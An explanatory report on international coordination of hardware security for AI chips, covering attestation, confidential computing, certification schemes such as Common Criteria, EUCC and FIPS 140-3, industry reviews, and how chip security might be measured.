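# International coordination on hardware security standards and benchmarks for AI compute

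## What makes AI hardware secure, and how can it prove it?

Companies and governments train and run AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for that work. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) used in data centers. AI compute consists of these chips and the servers, networks and data centers in which they work. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Customers all over the world buy or rent these chips, so a bank or a ministry may depend on machines that a foreign company designed and a different company operates.

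Hardware security covers the properties that let users rely on a machine that someone else operates. The parts are genuine, nobody has altered the firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware), and people with access to the machine, including its operator, cannot read or change the work on it without permission. International coordination means that governments and companies in different countries agree on what these properties require and how to test for them. Such agreements need precise terms. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that much of the technology exists as a patchwork, but governments can neither mandate it nor make agreements about it until standards specify what it is.

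### The parts of an AI server and what can go wrong

The American chipmaker AMD introduced Helios, a rack of AI servers, in a 2026 white paper. According to the paper, each of the rack's 18 compute trays holds four GPUs and one host processor, a general-purpose chip that runs the operating system and hands work to the GPUs. Network cards link the GPUs to other racks, and a separate card carries users' requests and the responses. A management module with its own Ethernet connection handles configuration and monitoring. In many servers, a baseboard management controller does this job. It is a small computer that lets staff restart or update the machine remotely, even when the host processor is off. Six switch trays join the rack's 72 GPUs into one pool, and each switch tray has its own processor and startup disk. Because an attacker needs only one unchecked device, security depends on checking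 all of the more than 200 devices that run firmware in a full rack, including the network cards.

The most valuable thing to steal is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, their security analysis of NVIDIA's H100 chip, that code and data must be unencrypted in a GPU's own memory while it computes. Code and data reach that memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a host processor and its devices, which someone with access to the server can tap. Earlier researchers showed they could reconstruct models by intercepting traffic on such connections.

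A saboteur might prefer to stop the machines or quietly corrupt their results. Altered firmware is useful to both thieves and saboteurs because it runs before the operating system and any security software, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove it. Attackers can deliver it through a remote update or through the supply chain, either at the factory or on the way to the data center.

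A dishonest operator has the most access of any attacker. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers. This attacker can write new firmware to a GPU, move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's, or pull it out of its slot.

### Who needs the proof

The owner of a server can lock the room it stands in, but cannot see what happened to the machine before delivery or what each update has changed since. For the owner, it is enough that every part can prove it is genuine and runs firmware published by its maker, and that no update is installed without the owner's consent.

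A customer who rents the server must also guard against its owner. Before sending a model or medical records to the machine, the customer needs evidence that the operator cannot read them. The technical solution is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Using such an environment to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. The customer's proof must cover both this isolation and the customer's own software running inside the environment. An owner checking a delivery has no interest in that software.

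A foreign government may have no contract with either of them, and it often wants to know how the chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues list claims that hardware might one day support: how much compute a training run consumed, how many chips a cluster connects, and where a chip is. Aarne adds that a developer could prove that a model runs with particular safeguards, ideally without revealing the weights. The owner's proof that a GPU is genuine and has current firmware is almost useless to such a government, because that GPU can train a forbidden model as well as a permitted one. The government may also distrust the chip's maker, which answers to another state's laws, and it must plan for an operator who has a national laboratory's help in opening the chip.

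### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware and software it runs, which others can check. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) set out the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical specifications. A device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. The manufacturer usually guarantees that the device can measure itself accurately and supplies the reference values that a healthy device should report. The document is informational and not binding, but its five authors worked for Fraunhofer SIT in Germany, Microsoft, Intel, Huawei and the small firm Sandelman Software Works, so engineers from rival countries have already agreed on a vocabulary.

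Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server with an H100. The encrypted model is already on the server's disk, and the company has kept the key.

The procedure begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret key, unique to each GPU, into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterward, and only one security processor inside the GPU can use it. A device signs statements with a private key like this, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A chain of certificates connects the device's public key to a root certificate that belongs to NVIDIA. The fused key and the unchangeable code that starts the chip form its root of trust, the small part of a device that everyone assumes is correct and uses to check the rest.

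The oldest specification for this part is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted as ISO/IEC 11889. China has its own trusted-computing module. A TPM is often a separate chip on the server's main board. Birkholz and colleagues note that it is passive, meaning another component has to send it the measurements it stores. The Trusted Computing Group's later Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) works without a separate chip. It combines the device's fixed secret with a fingerprint of the firmware to derive a new key, so different firmware produces a different key. The H100 derives its attestation key on the same principle.

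Caliptra goes beyond a specification by providing a finished design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into data center processors. Its circuit design and firmware are open source, so anyone can inspect them. It began in the Open Compute Project, a group in which data center operators share hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance now develops it. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute, but a committee of the four founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

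During secure boot, which begins when the power comes on, each component checks the maker's signature on the next component's firmware before it runs. On the H100, the order is an external security chip, if the board has one, then three small processors inside the GPU, the last of which appears to produce the attestation report. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* calls for signatures from both the maker and the owner, so an owner can refuse an update that the maker has approved. It follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines on firmware resilience, NIST SP 800-193, under which a platform should protect its firmware, detect corruption and recover from it.

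Secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. It doesn't tell an outsider which signed version is running, and an old version with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature. So the device also measures each boot stage by computing its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different number.

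A toy version shows how this catches a single changed byte. Each stage of the firmware is two bytes long, and a register on the chip starts at 0. For every byte (a number from 0 to 255), the chip multiplies the register's value by 31, adds the byte, and keeps only the last three digits.

| Stage | Genuine bytes | Register | Altered bytes | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firmware | 72, 15 | 247 | 72, 15 | 247 |
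| Runtime firmware | 200, 9 | 576 | 200, 10 | 577 |
| Driver | 33, 101 | 660 | 33, 101 | 621 |

In the middle row, 247 × 31 + 200 is 7,857, and keeping the last three digits gives 857. Then 857 × 31 + 9 is 26,576, which gives 576. If an attacker changes that 9 to a 10, the result is 577. Although the driver is unchanged, the chain now ends at 621 instead of the 660 the maker expects. The altered stage cannot hide the change, because the previous stage computed and stored the hash before any of the altered code ran, and the register accepts further bytes but no corrections.

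An attacker can fool the toy by also changing the last byte from 101 to 140, which returns the register to 660 so that the check passes. Real devices use hash functions for which nobody knows how to find such a compensating change. NVIDIA's network devices use SHA-384, which has more than 10<sup>115</sup> possible outputs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificates in the company's BlueField-3, a processor that manages a server's network traffic. One certificate contains the hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the next contains the hash of the runtime firmware. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* likewise makes a hash of the next program an input to the key calculation.

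The company's verifier, a program in its own virtual machine on the server, requests a report from the GPU. The request includes a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before, and the GPU must include it in what it signs. Without the nonce, an operator could record a report, install altered firmware and then replay the old report. The messages in this exchange follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a specification by DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computer equipment. The SPDM commands that NVIDIA's network devices accept include commands to fetch certificates, issue a challenge and fetch measurements (NVIDIA, 2025). On the H100, an SPDM session also produces the shared secret from which the driver and the GPU derive all their encryption keys.

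The verifier then follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root because part of the chain comes from the driver, and a compromised driver could supply a false root. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and it checks the signature on the report. Finally, it compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values in two signed files from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the GPU's firmware. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state. The result format in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has separate fields for the nonce and the measurements, so a customer can see which check failed.

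Checking the GPU is of little use if the server around it is compromised, and the verifier itself runs on that server. The host processor therefore has to attest too, and its evidence has to cover the virtual machine that the verifier runs in. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, its own service for the host and NVIDIA's for the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, a July 2026 paper, describes a system in which the host processor reports hashes of the virtual machine's startup software, and the machine receives the key to its encrypted disk only if they match the expected values. The company in the example would withhold its key until the GPU had passed as well, but the paper's system checks the GPU after startup. About every 72 minutes, each machine proves its state again, with the GPU's report embedded in the host's evidence, and the system marks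 a machine as offline if it fails any part of this check.

Once the key has been released, confidential computing has to protect the data. The host processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Traffic to the GPU is encrypted as it crosses PCIe, and the GPU blocks most other access from the host. Gu and colleagues measured this by reading every address in the H100's 16-megabyte control space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

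PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCIe, wrote the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which specifies how to admit a device to such a protected area. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and measurements, and the device locks its configuration. Only then can the device access the virtual machine's private memory directly. Direct access was not available on the server that Gu and colleagues tested, so all data had to pass through a shared buffer, where encryption or signatures protected it.

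### What current AI chips support

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption that also covers NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, in the next generation, so that a model spread over several chips stays inside the protected area. The Vera Rubin NVL72 of 2026 extends that area to a whole rack. Its host processor supports confidential computing, unlike the previous one. Customers can compare the processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload with reference measurements from NVIDIA. AMD's competing MI455X has a root of trust in its silicon and a trusted execution environment, and can encrypt its links to other GPUs. AMD (2026) also lists attestation at run time, after the device has started.

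| Specification | Written by | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE (device identity) | Trusted Computing Group | BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network devices | MI455X |
| SPDM (attestation messages) | DMTF | H100; ConnectX-7, -8 and -9; BlueField-3; NVLink 6 switch | MI455X |
| TDISP (admitting a device) | PCI-SIG | Vera Rubin NVL72 | MI455X, under the name "Trusted I/O" |

The other specifications do not fit such a table. A TPM belongs to the server more than to the AI chip, and the IETF architecture describes roles that any of these products can fill. A company's seat on the Caliptra committee does not show that a given chip contains the design.

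All of this comes from the makers' own documents. Support for the same specification does not yet mean that one program can check every chip, because each maker publishes its reference values in its own way. The IETF's documents on reference values and endorsements were still drafts in late 2025. Large systems are also harder to check. Birkholz and colleagues describe a composite device, such as a network router with several slots, in which one component collects the evidence of all the others and passes it on. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA said that the new racks brought the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

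The procedure is also available from a Chinese provider, despite the US-China rivalry over AI hardware. Alibaba Cloud documents how its customers can obtain a GPU's signed report over an SPDM-secured link and compare the measurements.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

A match with the reference values means that the firmware is what the maker released, but it may still be insecure. Birkholz and colleagues therefore write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". For example, on an H100 with genuine firmware, Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and its driver encrypt the content of their commands but leave much of the accompanying bookkeeping readable. An operator could follow which operations were running and change fields that determine the order or repetition of commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. Other teams have published attacks on the trusted execution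 environments of host processors, on which the GPU's protection depends.

Physical attack is a larger gap, because designers have mostly chosen not to defend against it. The H100's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the connections inside. Caliptra's covers fault injection and the measurement of power use or radiation, but excludes every attack that requires removing the package lid. These exclusions are reasonable for an owner who keeps the chips in a guarded building. They may make the protections inadequate for a government that wants to check chips held by another state, since that state can open as many as it likes. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, similarly finds that makers of commercial hardware mechanisms do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access,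 and that governance uses would need much more attack-resistant ones.

Attestation also cannot expose a dishonest manufacturer. In the H100 example, NVIDIA made the chip, issued the certificates, signed the firmware, published the reference values and ran the service that reports revoked certificates. If the company, or a government with power over it, put a backdoor into the official firmware, every check would pass. The IETF design lets a relying party forward the evidence to a verifier of its choice, so a foreign government could run its own. That would protect it against a false verdict, but not against reference values that describe compromised firmware. Open designs such as Caliptra reduce the problem because outsiders can read the code and compute the expected hashes themselves, but they still have to trust that the factory built the published circuit. With closed designs, they can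 check much less. In the H100's confidential mode, 1,042 control fields still returned non-zero values, and Gu and colleagues could find no public account of what each one does.

Attestation also has simpler limits. An operator can pass every check and then switch the machine off, and a report from one chip doesn't show whether there are other, undeclared chips.

### Standards, certifications, benchmarks and testbeds

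Someone therefore has to examine the hardware from outside, and the terms standard, certification, security benchmark and testbed are easy to confuse when describing how. A standard is a published specification or set of requirements that many parties agree to follow. SPDM, for example, specifies how a device answers a challenge, but a badly made device can still comply with it fully. A certification is a formal finding by an approved laboratory, after evaluation, that a product meets a standard. The Caliptra specification does not cover certification, so a chip may contain the Caliptra design without any laboratory having examined the product. A security benchmark is a fixed set of tests or attacks whose results allow products to be compared. The Blackwell paper has a title that begins with "Benchmarking", but it measures the speed of confidential computing, whereas a security benchmark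 would record which attacks succeed and what resources they require. A testbed is real hardware set up so that people can try out and attack security or verification methods under known conditions. The server Gu and colleagues used, with eight H100s and a known version of every driver, is a small private example.

Countries would benefit in different ways from sharing standards, certificates, benchmarks and testbeds. With a common standard, a verifier in one country can read the evidence from another country's chip, and a maker can build one product for many markets. A certificate that several countries accept spares the maker repeated evaluations and gives smaller states results they lack the laboratories to produce, but those who accept it must rely on a foreign laboratory's honesty. A shared benchmark requires less trust, because a government that doubts a published score can buy the chip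 and run the same attacks again. A shared testbed would spread the cost of hardware that few research groups can afford to damage, and would let specialists from several countries watch the same attack succeed or fail on the same machine.

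## When does one country accept another's security certificate?

A country accepts another's security certificate when the two have agreed in advance, and usually only up to a certain depth of testing. The widest such agreement for computer products had 36 member countries in August 2025. China and Russia are not members. The agreement covers certificates issued under the Common Criteria, a method of evaluating security that is also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Members recognize only the less demanding certificates from one another, while European Union states also accept much more demanding ones among themselves.

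### How a product gets a certificate

The Common Criteria are a catalog of requirements, and no product has to meet all of them. The maker selects from the catalog to write a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. Evaluators test the product against this document, so a certificate's value depends on what the target covers. If NVIDIA based a security target on the H100's threat model, which leaves out attackers who open the package, a laboratory could certify the chip without opening its package.

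A protection profile limits this freedom by setting out the threats and requirements for a whole category of products, such as electronic passports, without reference to any one maker's design. A profile that governments and industry from several countries write together under the recognition agreement is called a collaborative protection profile. The group responsible for network devices, ND iTC (2025), includes government agencies, companies, testing laboratories and academics. If two routers are certified against the same profile, a buyer knows that both makers had to deal with the same threats.

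The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At EAL2, the evaluators work from descriptions of the product's interfaces and basic design, run their own tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker with modest means could exploit. From EAL4, they also examine source code or, for hardware, the circuit design. A separate scale, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, describes how capable an attacker the product must withstand. Evaluators score possible attacks by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment they require. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the maker has added requirements to the level's standard set, often a higher AVA_VAN level.

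The maker hires a licensed laboratory, which examines the product and writes a technical report. A certification body, in many countries a government agency, reviews the report and issues the certificate. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a certification report and the security target must accompany every certificate. Foreign buyers can read these two documents, but normally not the laboratory's full technical report or the source code.

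### The Recognition Arrangement

The agreement among the 36 countries is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, and 13 that only accept them, including the United Kingdom, Israel, Indonesia and Pakistan. Belgium, Jordan, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus have since joined as accepting members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

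Besides China and Russia, the non-members include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are building large AI data centers. China has already adopted ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard, GB/T 18336. The obstacle is that China and the members have not promised to trust each other's laboratory findings.

Under the arrangement's 2000 version, members recognized each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since the 2014 revision, they recognize certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile that calls for the higher level. In both cases, recognition can also cover the maker's procedures for fixing flaws. If a product is certified at EAL3 or higher but conforms to no such profile, other members treat its certificate as EAL2 (Common Criteria, *Certified Products*). Germany's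 certification authority prints the arrangement's logo on its certificates with a note on how far recognition extends (BSI, *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*).

The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, without making products much more expensive or late. At EAL4, the results depend heavily on how well particular evaluators read source code and devise attacks, which a government cannot easily judge from abroad. A jointly written profile reduces the problem because it can specify the tests for one type of product. The revision leaves a large gap for AI hardware, though, because without a profile, recognition stops at a level where evaluators need not read the source code or consider an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory.

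### The European scheme

The EU's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has no such ceiling among member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created two assurance levels, "substantial" (AVA_VAN 1 and 2) and "high" (AVA_VAN 3 to 5), and every EU state must recognize both. Except in special cases, evaluators may use AVA_VAN 4 and 5 only where Europe has agreed on a detailed method for that kind of product. Such methods exist for smart cards and similar devices, including TPMs, and for devices in protective housings, such as payment terminals. The regulation's examples do not include GPUs.

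European governments have more reason to trust one another's results because they can inspect the people who produce them. At least every five years, a team of peers assesses each body that issues "high" certificates. The team visits the body and, for the specialized product categories, the laboratory, where it interviews the evaluators about their attack methods. Manufacturers may not certify their own products. The EUCC has also replaced the national schemes, which have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec.

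A country outside the EU needs a mutual recognition agreement with the EU. The country must have an independent public authority that can investigate and punish, and for "high" certificates it must also accept a joint equivalent of the peer assessments. Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital security companies, warned before the scheme began that recognition outside the EU was uncertain, and asked member states to uphold the CCRA in the meantime. In March 2025 the CCRA's members produced a document on how the arrangement can coexist with the EUCC, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has a procedure based on it. European makers can therefore still seek recognition abroad, within the CCRA's lower limits.

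### Cryptographic modules

Governments often want a separate check of the cryptographic module, the part that encrypts data and keeps the keys. It may be a chip, a card or a piece of software. The US standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, which has four security levels. The United States and Canada jointly run the validation program, so a single validation serves both governments. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, and the program reviews their results.

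FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own and refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*). The US government said it did this because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography all over the world (Federal Register, 2019). The ISO committee had itself based the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 on a draft of FIPS 140-3, according to *Documents of this program* (2008) from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.

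Even so, countries that share a standard still validate modules separately. Under the ISO standard, each national authority may substitute its own list of approved algorithms and some of its own tests, and NIST has done so. Japan runs its own program on the same ISO standards. South Korea's program, which its intelligence service oversees, has a Korean set of approved algorithms. An older post by atsec mentions mutual recognition between such programs only as a future possibility. Makers can save some effort by choosing a laboratory with several accreditations. ECSEC Lab's *Cryptographic Module Testing* describes a Japanese laboratory accredited for both the Japanese and the US-Canadian programs. The maker still needs a decision from each program.

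### One security chip, three foreign buyers

Suppose a company makes a TPM for the main board of AI servers. A certification body in Germany issues an EUCC certificate for it in 2026, at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN 4. The TPM does not conform to a collaborative protection profile. A server maker then offers servers containing it to ministries in France, Japan and China.

For the German evaluation, the chipmaker must provide design documents and, where necessary, source code. The laboratory and the certification body must protect this material. The chipmaker must also keep a specimen of the chip for at least five years after the certificate ends.

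France accepts the whole result, including the finding on resistance to attack. Recognition alone does not give its authorities access to source code. If someone later finds a serious vulnerability, the German authority shares information about its impact and the necessary changes, but the certification body's report to that authority must leave out how to exploit it. A French laboratory can also use the German evaluation when it evaluates a product that depends on the chip, and the German laboratory must share the relevant information with it.

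Japan accepts less, treating the certificate as EAL2 if it also qualifies under the CCRA. The ministry may still read the certification report and decide to rely on the attack tests, but Japan has not committed to doing so. If the ministry insists on a Japanese finding at the higher level, a laboratory has to repeat that part of the work, and the chipmaker has to show the laboratory the source code. Requiring validated cryptography would add another procedure under the Japanese program.

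In China the certificate has no formal standing. The authorities may require a full evaluation by a Chinese laboratory and ask for source code or circuit designs as a condition of approval. Neither the CCRA nor the EUCC limits such requests, so the chipmaker must comply or give up the sale. The work done for the German evaluation is still useful, because the documents are ready and the chipmaker has already fixed the flaws that the first laboratory found.

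| Buyer | What the buyer's country accepts | What a laboratory may repeat | Who may ask for source code or design data |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The full certificate | Nothing for the chip itself | The German laboratory and certification body |
| Japan | The equivalent of EAL2 | Deeper attack tests; cryptographic validation | Also a Japanese laboratory, if Japan requires further testing |
| China | Nothing automatically | The whole evaluation | Also the Chinese authorities and their laboratory |

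All three ministries still lack a certificate for the whole server. The German certificate covers the TPM but not the GPUs, network cards or management controller on the same board.

### Has anyone certified an AI chip?

The public lists contain many of the parts that surround AI chips. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists 521 certificates. Those from June 2026 include one for a SanDisk data center drive and one for a hardware cryptographic library from Nuvoton, which makes security and management chips for servers. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database, has 6,995 records, including new certificates from the same period for network switches and identity card software.

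Such entries do not rule out a certificate for some part of an AI chip. A validation can cover one block of a larger processor, as with the Qualcomm encryption engine on atsec's list. A GPU maker could likewise have only the GPU's security processor validated, leaving the rest unexamined. Buyers who see "certified" in an AI server's brochure therefore need to find out exactly which component and version the certificate covers. An EUCC certificate or its report must state whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it.

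The CCRA announced no collaborative protection profile for AI chips, finished or in preparation, in its news through December 2025. It has announced profiles for network devices, drive encryption, databases, biometric systems and office printers. The most similar profile covers dedicated security components, the parts of a device that protect its keys. Its first draft document came out in December 2016 and version 1.0 in September 2020, and version 2.0 was still open for comment in autumn 2024. At that pace, a profile for AI chips would take almost four years, while NVIDIA has released a new generation of data center GPUs about every two years.

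### The case against certificates

Slow work on profiles is one reason critics doubt that certification can keep up with AI hardware. Cryptographic validation is also slow. FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019, but NIST let validations under the previous standard stay active as late as September 2026. Before that date, ISO had already replaced the editions of its standards that FIPS 140-3 is based on, as atsec's *Exciting News* reported.

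The United Kingdom stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that evaluating individual products mattered less and less compared with good development, sound system design and quick responses to threats. It also cited limited demand from British buyers and developers. The UK still accepts foreign certificates, and recognition spreads the cost of an evaluation. atsec says it has completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and 52 of the products also appear on the US authority's list.

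A more serious problem for AI chips is that a certificate applies to a fixed version. Under the EUCC, products sold as certified must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. A data center that installs a firmware update to fix a vulnerability may end up running an uncertified version, but it remains vulnerable if it keeps the certified one. The EU has tried to make this easier. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) describes a draft amendment on certifying whole product series and on assurance continuity, the process of carrying a certificate over to a changed product. The European Commission adopted an amending regulation the same year. These rules may save makers some repeated work, but someone still has to judge whether a change affects security.

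Certified products can still have flaws. In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security posted a bulletin on its Common Criteria page about three vulnerabilities in Citrix's NetScaler network appliances. On the same page, the Centre warns that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

Critics also point out that the maker pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to keep its client happy. The EUCC also lets private companies act as certification bodies, and some have their own laboratories. atsec's certification body has approved two atsec laboratories, and *Current certifications*, published by the Swedish company Combitech, lists Combitech's own laboratory as the evaluator of products that Combitech certified. To limit such conflicts of interest, the regulation requires accreditation, independence between testing and certification, and spot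 checks on at least 4% of certificates a year. If the choice were random, a certificate valid for five years would have about an 18% chance of being checked. The body that issued the certificate does the check itself, so visits by foreign peers are probably the better safeguard, but they are compulsory only for bodies that issue "high" certificates.

### Faster reviews by the industry

Large cloud companies could not wait for a certificate each time a device's firmware changed. A former security chief in Microsoft's cloud division recalls in a blog post for IOActive (2023) that every device and its firmware needed a security assessment before entering a data center, which became impossible to scale. Other cloud companies were asking the same device makers for similar audits. In 2023 the Open Compute Project started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program (S.A.F.E.) so that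 one review could serve many customers. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs among the devices concerned.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the procedure from the reviewers' side. The maker hires an approved reviewer and supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The two agree on a threat model, and the reviewer then works within one of three scopes. Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities in a single component and can include reading the firmware's source code. Scope 2 adds the interaction between components. In one device, the reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, so that one could be used to attack the other. Scope 3 adds physical attacks. On another device, the team disturbed the main chip to try to get past secure boot, and soon showed that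 such attacks were plausible.

The maker then fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again. For the next firmware release, the reviewer concentrates on what changed, so S.A.F.E. suits frequently updated hardware much better than a conventional certificate does. Microsoft presented the reviews as a complement to Caliptra because they provide evidence that an outsider has examined the firmware a device reports. AMD was among the first to try this with an AI chip, and prototyped a short public report on its MI300X GPUs.

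S.A.F.E. reviews are faster but give buyers a less definite result. No device passes or fails, and a published report may list unfixed flaws. Reports are published only at the maker's request, so an unfavorable review can stay private. The program also had no design requirements for makers until January 2026, when the Open Compute Project added device-specific ones under the name S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The program is an industry arrangement, not an agreement between governments. A ministry in any country can read a published report, but it has to decide for itself how far to trust a reviewer whom the maker chose and paid.

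## How can the security of an AI chip be measured?

No accepted test gives buyers a number for comparing the security of two AI chips, although they have had such numbers for speed for years. A certificate records that a product met its own security target, and a S.A.F.E. report lists what one reviewer found.

### Why speed is easier to measure

Buyers use MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, to compare the speed of AI chips. The training score is the time a system needs to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. In the stricter of two divisions, all participants use the same model and data. Participants review one another's results before publication and publish their code so others can repeat the run.

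Performance benchmarks work because the workload stays the same whatever the chipmaker does, but attackers adapt to defenses. If a security benchmark consisted of twenty published attacks, a chipmaker could block those twenty and get a perfect score, and attackers would look for a different one.

Averages are also misleading in security. A chip that is slow at one task in ten is still useful for the other nine, but anyone who knows the one attack in ten that a chip fails to resist can extract its keys. A security result can also become wrong as soon as someone publishes a better attack, whereas an MLPerf result from 2024 still holds for the same hardware and software.

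### Scoring the effort behind an attack

Common Criteria evaluators come closest to scoring security numerically. They award points for the effort an attack requires, so a higher total means the product is harder to attack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They depend on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples, and equipment the attacker needs. Evaluators add points if the attack depended on special test samples from the maker.

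Each of the main factors counts twice, once for identification (devising the attack and showing that it succeeds) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another unit). The tables are based on the assumption that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, with full instructions from the first.

The TPM in the earlier example was certified at AVA_VAN 4, which requires it to resist a "moderate" attacker, meaning that any successful attack must score at least 25 points for difficulty. Suppose a laboratory recovers a key from this chip by measuring its power consumption.

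| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Documents under a nondisclosure agreement | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 | €10,000 to €200,000 | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | | 10 |

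The sum is 23, so the chip fails. The maker then adds random noise to the chip's power consumption. Identification now takes more than a month (5 points), and exploitation takes between a week and a month (6 points). The new sum is 27, so the chip passes.

The score is less objective than it looks. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months on attacks, so they have to estimate how long a slower attack would take. The maker may challenge the score, and the certification body settles any disagreement. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators also need not test vulnerabilities that only an attacker stronger than the maker claims the chip can resist could exploit.

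The tables also fit AI chips poorly because they were written for smart cards. An attack that destroys nine samples earns no points for access. Nine smart cards cost very little, but an H100 has sold for roughly $30,000, so nine would cost more than the €200,000 threshold for a higher equipment price band. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate factor for the window of opportunity, meaning the access an attacker can get to the device. A similar factor would suit chips in a guarded data center.

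### Testing for leaks

A side channel is a physical effect, such as power consumption, radiation or timing, that reveals something about the data inside a chip. Nobody can try every attack that exploits such leaks, as *Rosita* (2019) points out, so laboratories often begin by testing whether a chip leaks at all. The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, the basis of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825.

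The tester records the chip's power consumption many times during encryption, for example with one fixed input in the first group of recordings and random inputs in the second. If the chip leaks nothing, the two groups should have the same average at every moment. Welch's t-test measures how far apart the averages are, relative to the noise:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is a group's average, *s*² its variance and *n* the number of recordings. The tester reports a leak if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5. According to *Rosita++* (2021), this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 if the groups are similar in size and variance and contain more than 1,000 recordings in total.

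Suppose the average power is 50.12 milliwatts for the fixed input and 50.00 for random inputs, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With 5,000 recordings in each group, the denominator is √(4/5,000 + 4/5,000) = 0.04, so *t* is 0.12/0.04 = 3 and the chip passes. With 20,000 recordings in each group and the same averages, the denominator falls to 0.02, so *t* is 6 and the same chip fails.

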